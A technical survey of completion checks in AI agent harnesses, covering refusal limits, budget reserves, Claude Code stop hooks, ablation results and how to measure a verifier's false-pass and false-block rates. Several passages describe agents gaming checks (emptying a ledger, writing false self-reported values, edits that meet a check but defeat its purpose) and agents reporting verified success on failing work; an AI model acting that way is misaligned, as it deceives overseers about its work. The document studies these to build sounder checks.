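One refusal may be enough if the agent forgot a file. A faulty file may take several, since fixing one problem may reveal another. A sensible starting limit is three refusals, with an earlier stop if the agent tries to finish again without changing anything in the workspace. In that case the agent either disagrees with the check or can't meet its requirements, and repeating the same message is unlikely to help.

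If the refusal count resets whenever the agent makes progress, the agent may never reach the limit. It could repair `clean.csv` and break `dropped.csv`, then do the reverse, and each repair would look like progress. *Bounded Loops* analyses a similar problem in workflows where a failed step can send work back to an earlier one. If each step has its own repair budget, two steps can send work back and forth forever, so the paper requires one repair budget for the whole workflow.

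With *R* repairs allowed in total and at most *m<sub>v</sub>* attempts at step *v* between repairs, the maximum number of attempts is

(*R* + 1) × Σ *m<sub>v</sub>*.

Three steps with four attempts each allow at most 12 attempts without repairs and 3 × 12 = 36 with two repairs.

Retry limits can also multiply by accident. When Joshi simulated an overloaded model provider, one part of Crewroom tried each request three times and another part ran that process six times, making 18 requests. A harness that allows three refusals in each of three restarted sessions could refuse nine times. Every refusal should count towards the overall step limit. Joshi's list of common faults includes a code path that continues the loop without advancing the step counter, so the run never reaches its limit.

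More refusals also give a weak check more chances to accept bad work. If the check accepts a faulty submission with probability *α*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of *k* faulty submissions is 1 − (1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For *α* = 0.05, the chance rises from 5% with one submission to about 19% with four. A fixed test returns the same result for the same file, so only changed submissions add risk. The added risk is highest when the agent changes a file just enough to pass the test without doing the work.

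### Keeping budget for repair

Refusing a finish doesn't help if the agent has too few tokens left to fix its output. Liu and colleagues describe a cafeteria meal-planning task that required five files. One agent reached its token limit after writing four of them, and it scored zero because the calendar file, `meal_prep_calendar.ics`, was missing. Its instructions included advice to create files early and leave time for submission. An agent in the original harness, which lacked this advice, reached the same limit, but only after saving all five files.

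A token limit ends the run without a finish signal, so the harness should also run the check when the remaining tokens fall to a set reserve. With that check, it could have prompted the agent to stop its other work and write the calendar.

The reserve has to cover at least two calls at the end of the run, because writing a file and finishing takes at least that many. Later calls use more tokens because each call resends the conversation. The harness had a limit of two million tokens, and the agent reached it after 33 model calls, an average of about 60,000 tokens per call. If usage grew steadily from near zero, the last calls used about 120,000 tokens each. A reserve of 10%, or 200,000 tokens, would then cover only one such call, while a reserve of 25%, or 500,000 tokens, would cover four.

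Starting a fresh conversation makes the reserve last longer, because the agent no longer has to resend the old one. KISS Sorcar does this for long tasks by prompting the agent to call `finish` at a set step before the limit, with the success flag off, the continue flag on and a chronological summary of its work. A new session then starts from that summary. If the agent reaches the limit without doing so, the harness saves the transcript and has another model summarise it. For a missing `report.md`, the new session would need little more than the task text, the paths of the finished files and the refusal message.

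When a search restarts in NavHarness, the agent gets a note that separates places the previous agent searched from places it ruled out, and gives the evidence for each exclusion. Zhao and colleagues found that these structured notes worked better than ordinary summaries of the same length. When an agent is sent back to finish its output files, a note could similarly distinguish a file that exists from one that has passed its tests.

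The harness should also keep some time in reserve. The tasks Liu and colleagues used had time limits ranging from 10 minutes to an hour. Huang and colleagues allow 10 minutes for a check script, which would use up all of the shortest limit, so the harness should either not count checking time against the agent's limit or set a much shorter limit for the check.

### Stop hooks and `/goal` in Claude Code

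Claude Code lets users add a closure check without changing the harness. According to Anthropic's documentation, a `Stop` hook can run a command when Claude finishes responding, but not when the user interrupts it. If the command exits with code 2, Claude Code prevents the stop and passes the command's error output to Claude. The command can also prevent the stop by exiting with code 0 and printing JSON that contains the decision `block` and a reason.

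This script sends Claude back once if `report.md` is missing or has a size of zero:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
input=$(cat)
if [ "$(echo "$input" | jq -r '.stop_hook_active')" = "true" ]; then
  exit 0
fi
if [ ! -s /app/report.md ]; then
  echo "report.md is missing or empty. Write the summary to /app/report.md." >&2
  exit 2
fi
exit 0
```

Claude Code sets `stop_hook_active` to true when Claude is already continuing because of a stop hook. The script checks this field so that it can let Claude finish on the next attempt. Without that check, the script could keep refusing when Claude cannot write the file. To refuse more than once, the script would have to store its own count.

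The exit codes are easy to get wrong. Most programs report failure with code 1, but Claude Code treats that as an error in the hook and lets Claude stop. The Python test runner `pytest` returns 1 when tests fail, so a hook that just runs `pytest` would not block a finish with failing tests. A faulty hook can also block a finish. Python exits with code 2 if it can't find the script it was told to run, so a misspelled file name in the hook's settings would send Claude back to work.

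With the `/goal` command, the user writes a completion condition instead of a script. After each turn, a small model judges from the conversation whether Claude has met the condition. If not, Claude starts another turn. The judging model does not open files or run commands, so the condition should require evidence in the conversation, such as a directory listing that shows `report.md` and its size. Confident language in a transcript misled the judges in Advani's study, and a condition such as "the report is finished" could cause the same error here. A stop hook is more reliable for checking that a file exists, while `/goal` can handle conditions that are hard to write as code.

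### What to record when the run ends

When the agent reaches the refusal limit, the harness has to let the run end, but it should not record a normal finish. Joshi recommends recording exactly one reason for every ending. The record for a closure check should also include the result for each file, the number of refusals and what the agent claimed. NavHarness stores the agent's claim and the judge's verdict separately, since later tasks may rely on the record. The harness should leave the files in place, because a partial result may still be useful.

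Other programs often read only the exit code. If the harness exits with code 0 after its check has failed, a script that publishes the results will treat the run as a success. This can happen when the harness's exit code reflects only whether its own process ended normally, not the result of the check. It can also happen in the shell. By default, `python check.py | tee check.log` returns the exit code of `tee`, which is normally 0 even if `check.py` found a missing file. In bash, the `pipefail` setting prevents this.

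A harness could return exit code 0 only when every required file passed, and use separate codes for failed files, unverified files and a broken checker. The publishing script could then hold back a run without `report.md` and flag a run for human review if `clean.csv` had not changed.

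## How much completion checks raise task success

Completion checks raise success in most controlled comparisons, but the size of the gain depends on the model and on what the check does. On a very small model, a set of checks in the harness raised the average score by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. On GPT-5.4, a guard that inspected submissions raised the pass rate by about three percentage points. Messages that only told the agent to check its work again changed average pass rates by between −0.5 and +6 points, and in at least one run the extra testing left the work in a failing state. None of these studies tested a missing-file check by itself on a frontier model, so any figure for that check alone is an inference.

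### Six interventions on a 2B model

Wang and Huang ran the most direct experiment, on their harness Mingbird. When the agent tries to finish, Mingbird can intervene in six ways:

1. It refuses the finish if the agent has done no work.
2. It runs the task's own tests, if the working directory contains any, and refuses if they fail.
3. It compares the agent's closing summary with the files on disk.
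4. It checks whether the agent has completed its plan.
5. It reminds the agent to bring its to-do list up to date.
6. It shows the agent the task text again and requires a self-check before the next attempt to finish.

As described, none of the six builds a list of required files from the task text. The third comes closest to a closure check.

The sixth intervention adds about one turn and may change nothing. In one run, a 12B model finished a literature review, and Mingbird showed it the 1,648-character task text again. The model left its files unchanged and called finish again, with a better summary that named the three files it had written.

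Wang and Huang measured the value of the interventions by switching them off in two steps on 18 tasks they had not used to develop the harness. They used Gemma 4 E2B, a model with two billion effective parameters. They ran each of the three versions three times on every task, a total of 162 runs, with the same prompt, tools and context limit.

| Interventions switched on | Average score | Loss against all six | 95% interval for the loss |
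|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.861 | – | – |
| To-do reminder and self-check only | 0.755 | 0.106 | 0.043 to 0.177 |
| Self-check only | 0.710 | 0.152 | 0.064 to 0.246 |

Most of the loss came from switching off the first four interventions, the guards. The to-do reminder accounted for the remaining 0.045, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.111, so it may have no effect. The self-check, which makes the agent reread the task, stayed on throughout, so the 0.152 measures what the other five interventions add to it. The experiment did not test a harness with no checks. Wang and Huang also switched off five unrelated mechanisms one at a time on the same tasks, such as the one that interrupts repeated tool calls, and found no detectable effect from any of them.

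The score gives partial credit, so a gain of 0.152 does not mean that the agent completed 15 more tasks in every hundred. Intermediate files and other milestones count for four sevenths of the score, and final outputs for three sevenths. In a data-cleaning task from the project's main suite, all five scored items test only whether a file exists or a script compiles. The scored items in other tasks check for particular strings, sections or a minimum length. A check that gets the agent to write a missing file can therefore raise the score even if the contents are poor.

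When the tested version rejected an agent's attempt to finish, it also added the normal success result to the conversation, which may have weakened the rejection. A later release fixed this flaw.

There is little evidence on any single guard. Wang and Huang switched off only the test guard, with one run per task, on the two tasks where the agent could see the scorer's own test file. With the 2B model, the score fell from 1.0 to 0.571 on a bug-fixing task, because the agent left two tests failing, and from 1.0 to 0.969 on the other task. With a 4B model, neither score changed. The larger drop shows how useful the scorer's tests are to a weak agent, but a closure check would not normally have them.

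### What happened after refused finishes

A separate comparison tested an earlier release of Mingbird with four models from 2B to 35B. Mingbird rejected at least one attempt to finish in 40 of the 72 runs. A missing file, an outdated plan or a failing test could each cause a rejection. Of those 40 runs, 20 ended with a complete set of files, 36 earned at least half credit, and one scored zero.

These counts don't show how much the refusals helped. Some of the 20 agents might have noticed the problem themselves or already had a complete set, and there was no comparison in which the same runs were allowed to end at the first attempt. Refusals were also more common in runs that went badly. Across all 72 runs, 26 of the 32 without a refusal failed no test of a final output, compared with 20 of the 40 with one. The likelier explanation for this gap is that the check fired on the harder runs, not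 that it did harm.

### A submission guard on GPT-5.4

The best evidence for a stronger model comes from *Beneath the Surface*, which studied the parts of the evolved version of MiniSWE separately. Wang and colleagues added only the guard described earlier, which gives each warning just once, to the original agent. They then ran the agent with GPT-5.4 eight times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.

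| Version of MiniSWE | Average pass rate | Tasks solved at least once in eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9% | 86.5% |
| With a generic reminder | 65.9% | 84.3% |
| With the evolved written instructions | 67.7% | 88.8% |
| With the guard | 69.1% | 87.6% |
| Full evolved agent | 70.2% | 87.6% |

The guard raised the success rate by 3.2 points, or about 23 more successes in 712 runs. The share of tasks solved at least once rose by only 1.1 points, or one task. So most of the gain came from more consistent success on tasks the original agent already solved some of the time, as one would expect from a check that catches careless finishes.

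The evidence for the gain is only suggestive. The original agent's pass rate varied across its eight runs with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, which gives its average a standard error of about 1.8 points. The guard's average is also uncertain. The researchers chose this agent partly because it had the largest measured improvement among the evolved versions of MiniSWE on this benchmark, and choosing that way tends to favour lucky results.

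The evolution process had used 69 of the 89 tasks to develop and select changes. The full agent improved on the 20 held-out tasks, but on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer programming jobs, its average pass rate was 21.1%, below the original's 23.5%. Wang and colleagues did not test the guard alone on DeepSWE, so the guard may not be responsible for the decline.

Extra checks don't necessarily make an agent more expensive overall. The full evolved agent cost $0.64 per run on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with $0.77 for the original. The $0.64 reflects all the changes to the agent, and the guard's own cost is unknown.

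### Refusing every first finish

Unlike both of these systems, the "completion gates" in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* do not check the agent's work. When the agent first replies without a tool call, the harness sends the same fixed message whether the agent has done everything right or written no files. It then accepts the agent's next attempt to finish.

Zhang and colleagues compared eight such gates with nine other designs. They tested seven coding models on about 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports from open-source projects. Each model attempted every task three times per design. Without added verification, the models averaged 55.1% on Terminal-Bench and 70.9% on SWE-bench.

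The mildest gate message, a request to reread the changes and look for mistakes, raised the averages by only 0.7 and 0.5 points. Other versions are instructions to run what was changed and read the output. The bluntest, "reject completion", is a claim that an automated verification pass has found the task incomplete. No such pass has taken place, but this message worked better than the request to reread.

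| Design | Gain on Terminal-Bench, points | Gain on SWE-bench, points | Cost relative to no added verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | 3.3 | 3.9 | 1.08× and 0.94× |
| Gate: recheck by running the work, early trigger | 4.8 | 4.1 | 1.13× and 1.20× |
| Gate: reject completion, three versions | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76× and 1.48–1.56× |
| Review by a second model, four versions | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25× and 1.00–1.04× |

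Small differences in this table could be due to chance. If each run is treated as an independent draw, the seven-model averages have a standard error of up to about three points, and a single model's result is much noisier. The models also responded very differently to the gates. On Terminal-Bench, all eight gates raised the pass rate of Qwen3.8-Max, by 4.0 to 13.3 points, while six of the eight lowered that of Kimi-K2.7-Code.

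Rejection adds many steps to a run because agents act on it. When the rejection was sent as a user message, the typical agent worked for another 12 to 19 steps, depending on the model, and changed files in 86–96% of the reopened runs. After the request to reread, it worked for another 4 to 6 steps and changed files in 38–66% of runs.

Sometimes the extra work finds a fault. In one task, the agent had to write a pattern that extracts dates from log lines containing an IP address. An agent built on MiniMax-M2.5 saved a pattern and declared the task finished. After the rejection, it ran 26 tests, all of which passed, and then tried a line with the date before the address, which the pattern missed. The agent corrected the pattern and passed the grader. A check that the required file existed would have accepted the faulty version, so this gain came from more testing and not from finding missing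 output.

Many agents never reached the gate. For Kimi, only about half to two thirds of runs did, depending on the design. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried an early trigger, which also sends the message when 80% of the time limit has passed. It raised rejection's average gain from 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and from 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench. This supports the earlier advice to also run a closure check before the budget runs out.

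A closure check should cost far less than these gates because it reopens only the runs that fail its tests. If an agent fails 45% of its tasks and 5% of those failures involve missing files (the rough share estimated earlier), an accurate check would reopen about 2% of all runs. Even if each reopened run cost 70% more, the average cost would rise by less than 2%.

### When extra checking damages the work

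An agent that resumes work can break something. In the task `git-multibranch`, the agent has to set up a server that publishes two branches of a code repository as web pages, each with prescribed text. Kimi-K2.7-Code set up the server, reported that it had verified the whole workflow, and tried to finish. The harness then sent the request to recheck the work by running it.

Kimi wrote an end-to-end test. To see whether the pages would update, it added new lines to both branches and published them. It never removed the lines, and its final report described the main page as containing the prescribed text plus a unique string. The grader failed the run. In the run without a gate, Kimi also tested the server, but it restored the exact text before finishing and passed.

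The first version wasn't graded before the gate, so it might have failed too. But the remaining fault came from the test. On the same task, a different model deleted its repository while testing, as described earlier.

An agent's own tests can also make it fail by leaving extra files behind. Another Terminal-Bench task requires a single source file that works as both C and Python, with nothing else in the folder. The original MiniSWE agent passed it once in eight attempts. In the failed attempt that Wang and colleagues examined, it left compiled test programs and a script next to the source file. An evolved version that left only the required file passed in all eight attempts.

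A closure check can reduce these risks by not reopening a run whose files have all passed. When it blocks an agent from finishing, its message can include instructions to test on a copy and remove anything the agent created for the test.

### Review by a second model

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, review by a second model gave a better return than reopening every run. The reviewer was Qwen3.7-Plus, which is cheaper than most of the models it reviewed. If it approved the work, the run ended. Otherwise, the agent received a list of specific defects and had one chance to fix them, and the harness accepted the next version without another review.

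The best review design raised task success on Terminal-Bench by 9.5 points, compared with 6.0 for the best gate. On SWE-bench the best gains were almost equal, at 6.6 and 6.2 points, but the reviews cost much less. The gap was wider on 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as games and charts, where human raters compared the results with the unmodified agent's. The review designs' win rate exceeded their loss rate by 13 to 24 points, compared with 3 points for the one gate tested.

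In one Terminal-Bench task, the reviewer caught an error that the agent's own comparisons had missed. Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite a COBOL program in Python so that it produced identical data files. The reviewer tried a payment larger than the account balance, and the Python version wrote a minus sign that COBOL's unsigned field leaves out, making the file one byte too long. The agent used that example to reproduce the error, fixed the formatting and passed the grader. Without the reviewer, the agent also reported success after its own comparisons, but it failed.

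In another task, the reviewer correctly found that a program did not finish cleaning up after a user cancelled it, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent had fixed the problem.

More reviewing raised pass rates a little further. With one of the review designs, one reviewer and one round gave an average pass rate of 62.7% on Terminal-Bench at $0.47 per run. Four rounds gave 66.1% at $0.77, and four reviewers in one round gave 65.8% at $0.62. Four reviewers cost less than four rounds because the agent received all their objections together and revised its work once. However, a second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's pass rate from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

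The reviewer and a closure check both reopen a run only when they find a problem, and both can report what it is. But the reviewer finds many defects that a file test can't, so its gains are not an estimate of what a file test would achieve.

### Instructions without a check

A closure check is needed only if code that verifies the agent's files works better than telling the agent to verify them. All three studies tested such instructions, and the results were inconsistent.

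Wang and Huang added a sentence to each of their 18 held-out tasks, telling the agent to reread the task, verify every required output and continue if anything was missing. They ran the 2B model on these tasks in Mingbird and three other open-source harnesses.

| Harness | Score without the instruction | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.845 | 0.801 |
| goose | 0.327 | 0.281 |
| agent-mini | 0.254 | 0.308 |
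| opencode | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The instruction did not bring any of the other harnesses close to Mingbird, and Wang and Huang conclude that it is no substitute for the completion checks. The comparison supports a narrower claim, because Mingbird differs from the other harnesses in many ways besides its checks. With only one run per task, the gap between Mingbird and goose is also uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction. The earlier ablation is better evidence, because the self-check alone already made the agent reread the task before finishing, and adding the other five interventions still raised the score by 0.152.

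In MiniSWE, GPT-5.4 received a generic reminder to inspect any available tests, run the closest end-to-end check on the final output, and not submit while a relevant check was failing. As the table above shows, the average pass rate was 65.9% both with and without the reminder. In Codex, the rate was 69.9% without a generic reminder and 65.7% with one.

More specific instructions did somewhat better. The evolved instructions for MiniSWE were to look for the real acceptance test in the first one or two commands, and to treat any edit after a successful check as cancelling that check. They raised the pass rate by 1.8 points, a little over half the gain from the guard.

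Zhang and colleagues raised scores by an average of more than three points on each of Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench by adding a short instruction to the system prompt. Putting the same instruction in the user's message raised scores by 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench and lowered them by 1.1 on SWE-bench. Since an instruction takes almost no effort to add, a developer can reasonably include one, but should not count on it to make the agent deliver every file.

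### Why the gains differ

**Model size.** Small models have more to gain because they often stop before doing the work. In the wider comparison by Wang and Huang, the three other harnesses made 54 runs with the 2B model. In 53 of them the agent stopped within two minutes, although it had at least 90, and 31 scored zero. A harness that refuses such a finish can recover a lot of credit. Mingbird's lead over the best other harness was largest at this size:

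| Model size | Mingbird | Best other harness |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.821 | 0.271 |
| 4B | 0.876 | 0.801 |
| 12B | 0.906 | 0.772 |
| 35B | 0.941 | 0.896 |

These comparisons do not measure how the value of the checks changes with model size, because they compare whole harnesses, with one run per task and a different model at each size. At 4B and 35B, the lead is small enough to be chance. At 2B, the ablation's 0.152 would be 12% to 45% of Mingbird's lead once its uncertainty is included, but the two figures come from different tasks and harness versions.

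The earlier estimate that about 5% of failed runs lack a required file suggests that checking for those files would raise stronger models' success rates by at most a few points. The guard's 3.2-point gain on GPT-5.4 is in that range, but this may be a coincidence because the guard also warns about tests and damaged software packages.

A check that runs code can give the agent a fact it did not have, such as a failing test or a missing file. An agent that is only asked to look again has to find the fault with the same understanding of the task that produced it. This may explain why the MiniSWE guard did better than a reminder with similar advice, and why a reviewer's example helped where the agent's own tests had passed. Forced rejection is a partial exception. It raised the averages without giving the agent any information, but it did so by making agents work much longer, which is why it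 cost so much.

Each positive result comes from several changes made together. The Mingbird ablation switches off four guards at once, and the MiniSWE guard combines five kinds of warning with helper code for running tests.

The effect of verification is harder to isolate when a model rewrites the whole harness. In *RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol revises the harness around a small open model. A revision can change the prompts, memory, planning rules, tool use or internal verification. When the system could revise only the harness, Qwen3-4B's average on two code-writing benchmarks rose from 48.3% to 63.4%. The result does not show how much of this gain, if any, came from better verification.

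More checks do not guarantee a better harness. Wang and Huang reran nine tasks on a later release of Mingbird, which had finish checks that covered more cases and many other changes. The 2B model's average fell from 0.914 to 0.788. With the 4B model, the largest loss came from a run in which the agent alternated between loading two instruction files until it reached its step limit. It never wrote an output or tried to finish, so there was no attempt for the finish checks to reject.

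An experiment on a plain file check would need two controls: the same harness without the check, and a harness that reopens equally many runs with an uninformative message. The second is needed because the rejection results show that extra work alone can raise the pass rate. Detecting a rise from 66% to 69% with 80% power at the 5% significance level would require roughly 3,800 independent runs per version. Repeating the same tasks under every version would reduce that number, but the 712 runs per version in the MiniSWE study are probably still too few to measure a gain of two or three points with confidence.

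## Measuring how often a check is wrong

A closure check that makes no errors on the faults its developers tested can still accept nearly a quarter of the files that have a different fault. Measuring these errors takes far less computation than measuring how much the check improves task success, because a developer can run the check on saved files without running an agent.

### Two error rates

A false pass and a false block each have their own rate, with its own denominator:

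false-pass rate = bad finishes accepted ÷ all bad finishes

false-block rate = good finishes refused ÷ all good finishes

A check's false-pass rate and false-block rate don't mean much separately, because a check can bring the first to zero by refusing everything or the second to zero by accepting everything.

Suppose agents claim to have finished 100 tasks. In 60 the work is right, in 10 a required file is missing, and in 30 every file exists but the content is wrong. The check tests only for missing files.

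| | Finishes | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work is right | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| A file is missing | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Content is wrong | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 88 | 12 |

The check blocks 3 of the 60 correct finishes, a false-block rate of 5%. Its false-pass rate is 10% for finishes with missing files (1 of 10) but 78% for all bad finishes (31 of 40), so a published rate is useful only with a statement of which faults it covers. Of the 88 finishes the check accepts, 57 (65%) are correct, compared with 60% without the check.

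When faults are rare, most refusals can be mistaken even if the false-block rate is low. Here 3 of the 12 refusals are mistaken. If a stronger agent got 90 of 100 tasks right and left out a file in 2, the check would, at the same error rates, refuse about 4.5 good finishes and 1.8 bad ones.

### When a refusal is worth its risk

The 65% leaves out what happens to the 12 agents that the check sends back. Some will fix their work, and some may spoil work that was right. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) measured both effects for a model that answered 1,319 test questions. A detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 were right. When the model tried those questions again, it corrected 58 of the wrong answers and replaced 50 of the right ones with wrong ones. The net gain was 8 correct answers, although 88% of the flags were correct.

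Let *p* be the share of refusals that are justified, *R* the share of bad work that a retry repairs, and *D* the share of good work that a retry damages. Refusing helps on average only if *pR* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which means

*p* > *D* / (*R* + *D*).

In that experiment *R* was 12.3% and *D* was 74.6%, so at least 86% of the flags had to be correct for retries to help. A closure check should need a much lower percentage, because an agent that learns that `report.md` is missing can write it and leave the other files alone. If the agents in the example repair 7 of the 9 bad finishes and spoil 1 of the 3 good ones, 66 of the 100 tasks end up correct.

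### How retries compound the error

By the earlier formula for repeated submissions, a check with a 5% false-pass rate has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>) of accepting at least one of five independent failing attempts, and about a 40% chance with ten. *Bounded Loops* points out that reliability figures usually omit the number of attempts. A harness that allows one attempt and a harness that allows ten would report the same error rate if they used the same check.

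The formula understates the risk if the agent learns from each refusal what the check tests. *Bounded Loops* proposes measuring the false-pass rate separately for first attempts, second attempts and so on, but reports no such measurement.

Extra attempts also go mostly to tasks that the agent cannot do. Suppose that the agent has a 0.8 probability of success per attempt on 50 of 100 tasks and cannot do the other 50. The check accepts all correct work and 5% of bad submissions. With one attempt per task, it accepts 43 submissions, 40 of them (93%) correct. With up to five attempts, it accepts about 61, 49 of them (80%) correct. The fifth attempt adds about two false passes and almost no correct work. This fits a 2024 result by Stroebl and colleagues, summarised in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), that the best number of attempts is often small when unit tests sometimes pass wrong code.

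### Checks that pass when nothing is there

*Bounded Loops* describes two defects that cause false passes and are hard to find by reading code. Varun Pratap Bhardwaj, Garima Singh and Arun Pratap Bhardwaj wrote both the paper and the checks it tests, which come from their own catalogue of 69 agent tasks. Each task has a faulty starting file, instructions and a check. All three list themselves as independent researchers, and the first author is also affiliated with a company called Qualixar.

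The first defect is vacuity. A check is vacuous if it passes when the thing it should test is absent. This function for the orders task is an example:

```python
def dates_ok(rows):
    return all(valid_date(row["date"]) for row in rows)
```

If `clean.csv` has a header and no rows, `all` has nothing to test and returns `True`. The same fault can occur when the code collects the bad rows in a list and passes if the list is empty. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote a scanner to find vacuous tests in their own software, and its first version missed this second case.

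In one task, an agent had to repair a ledger that did not balance. The check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. The instructions forbade deleting rows, but no code enforced the ban. The corrected check records the identifiers of the original transactions and requires all of them to be present, so it also catches an agent that deletes only a few.

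Another check was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built a search pattern from the abbreviations in a list of known law reports, then looked up every citation that matched. When the researchers tested it with an invented case, "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100", the case passed because F.3d was not on the list, so the citation was never looked up. The check was weakest on the citations it most needed to catch, because an invented citation may well name an unlisted series.

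The usual fix is to require that enough of the material being checked exists before testing anything about it. But setting the minimum too high causes false blocks, which the row-count rule for `dropped.csv` described earlier avoids.

Vacuous checks also occur in established benchmarks. *Veritas* tested the official verifiers of tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, with runs that did nothing and with near misses. A near miss might skip one required step, for example. On 89 tasks the verifier made no errors. On 33 others it rejected the run that did nothing but accepted at least one near miss. On 23 tasks it had nothing to check, so a run that did nothing received full marks.

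### Checks that use the agent's own values

The second defect is self-attestation, in which the agent supplies the value that the check tests. Suppose the agent in the orders task also writes `stats.json`, and the check requires its `rows_lost` field to be 0. An agent that lost 25 rows can still write 0, by mistake or on purpose. Requiring the file to exist doesn't help, because the agent did write it. The check has to count the rows in `orders.csv`, `clean.csv` and `dropped.csv` itself.

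The examples in *Bounded Loops* come from the software around the checks. One rule required every passing verdict to include a written reason. The code tested whether the reason was empty by calling a method on the reason object itself, so an object with no text could pass if its own version of the method returned "looks-fine". In another case, an installer's test used a fake Python interpreter that always reported a successful installation. The test passed, but the installer failed on the many real systems that block that kind of installation.

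The same problem is common in verifiers that models write. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) built a benchmark of long computer tasks and examined the final verifier for each of 135 tasks. It found that 76 of these verifiers referred only to values computed during the run, so an agent whose outputs agreed with each other could pass even if they were all wrong. The researchers fixed this by tying each verifier to the reference answer. A closure check has no reference answer, but it can compare the outputs with input files that the agent is not allowed to change.

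### Testing a check with damaged files

The obvious way to test a check is to write some faulty files and see whether it refuses them. But a developer who writes both the check and the faults will mostly think of faults that the check already covers. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead used mutation testing, a method that programmers have applied to test suites since the 1970s:

1. Take a finished file that an agent produced and the check accepted.
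2. Apply an edit with a known effect, such as emptying the file or replacing its text with filler. Record the result as defective before running the check.
3. Apply harmless edits to other copies, and record those as good.
4. Run the check on every copy. Accepted defective copies are false passes, and refused good copies are false blocks.

To keep the program that makes the edits from depending on the checks, an automatic test reads the program's code and fails if it imports a check, opens a check's source, treats a named task specially or starts another program. The paper concedes that the programmers may still remember things about the checks.

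Recording the label first also keeps testers from excluding the wrong edits. Testers normally exclude edits that make no real difference. If they exclude every edit the check missed, they remove all the false passes, and the measured false-pass rate is zero however bad the check is.

Emptying a file is crude damage, so the researchers also had five coding agents write subtler edits. Each agent received a task's stated purpose and a finished file, but not the check, and had to meet the requirement as written while defeating its purpose. The agents kept the heading of a contract clause but reversed the obligation below it, wrote a test that tested nothing, and split a password across two strings so that a search would miss it. Their 38 edits exposed 16 defects.

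Another edit, not counted among the 38, was harmless. An agent had changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and labelled the result as broken, but the check correctly accepted it because the two numbers are equal. A tester who trusted the label would have changed a check that was already correct.

### The 47 defects and the misleading zero

The tests covered 57 of the 69 tasks and found 47 defects in checks that had passed review and shipped. *Bounded Loops* calls all 47 vacuous, but its own breakdown does not support that:

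| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted damaged work | 20 |
| Still accepted damaged work after a partial repair | 14 |
| Reported "cannot run" instead of refusing bad work | 11 |
| Refused good work | 2 |

Only the 34 cases in the first two rows are false passes, and a check that refuses good work is not vacuous. The total is not a count of distinct faulty checks, because it also includes regression tests, which the researchers added to keep each defect from returning.

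The 11 cases of "cannot run" had distorted the results. At one stage, 84 of 233 edited files got that verdict, often because the file was empty or malformed. The researchers had excluded these files from the denominator, so the false-pass rate looked perfect for the rest. An earlier version of the test program had also silently skipped every check that was not a simple command. A tester should therefore report how many cases produced no verdict and treat any unexplained gap as a fault in the test.

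After repairing the checks, the researchers ran them on the same damaged files and found no false passes. They then left the checks unchanged and tried a new kind of damage that removed a file's content but kept its structure. This left data files with field names but no values, documents with headings but no text, and programs with functions but no code inside them.

| Test | Damaged files accepted | 95% interval | Harmless edits refused |
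|---|---|---|---|
| Original damage, after repairs | 0 of 171 | up to 2.2% | 0 of 62 |
| Edits by agents, after repairs | 0 of 38 | up to 9.2% | none tested |
| New damage, same checks | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 14.4–35.4% | 0 of 35 |

The zeros show only that the repairs had dealt with the faults in the original test set. Three of the 14 new false passes came from an incomplete repair. The researchers had earlier fixed a check that accepted an operations manual with all its headings but nothing under them. They had not fixed three similar checks, for a privacy policy and two kinds of contract, that had the same fault. The original tests could not reveal this because emptying a file also removes its headings.

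The first count was 21 false passes out of 67. The researchers compared all 21 with the task instructions and found that seven of the files were not defective. For example, one task required tests without fixed waiting times, and deleting the code inside the tests had also removed the waiting times.

The 23.3% applies to one kind of damage on one set of checks, and the same people wrote the tasks, the checks and the program that made the edits, so it does not estimate how often agents get bad work past a check. The comparison between 0% and 23.3% is more useful than either figure alone, and it is more credible because the researchers published it even though it counts against their own product.

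### Why false blocks go unnoticed

Developers tend to know where their check is too lenient but not where it is too strict. Before the damage tests, Bhardwaj and colleagues had found six defects by hand and compared them with the documentation, which mentioned three of the four false passes and neither of the two false blocks. In one of the false blocks, a check on software dependencies refused a valid way of spacing the text. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the pattern is plausible because a developer who decides not to cover a fault may write that down, whereas a valid format that the check refuses is usually one the developer never thought of.

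False blocks also tend to come from a few very bad checks. In *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well models write verifiers, 88–96% of each model's false blocks came from verifiers that refused every test case for their task, good and bad. In a separate batch of 222 verifiers, roughly a third refused everything. A closure check does the same when its required list contains a wrong entry, such as the nonexistent `/app/orders.csv`. Running the check on a single good output would expose most of these faults before any agent is subject to it.

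### Adding a model as a second judge

A developer may want to add a model to judge content, which a file test cannot do well. If the harness accepts a finish only when both the file test and the model pass it, adding the model cannot increase the number of false passes, because every accepted finish must still pass the file test. For the same reason, adding the model cannot reduce the number of good finishes refused, and may increase it. *Bounded Loops* proves this for any second judge, however inaccurate.

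Suppose that in the example with 100 finishes, the model rejects 12 of the 30 with wrong content but also 6 of the 57 good ones that the file test accepted.

| | File test | File test and model |
|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate | 31/40 (78%) | 19/40 (48%) |
| False-block rate | 3/60 (5%) | 9/60 (15%) |
| Accepted finishes that are right | 57/88 (65%) | 51/70 (73%) |

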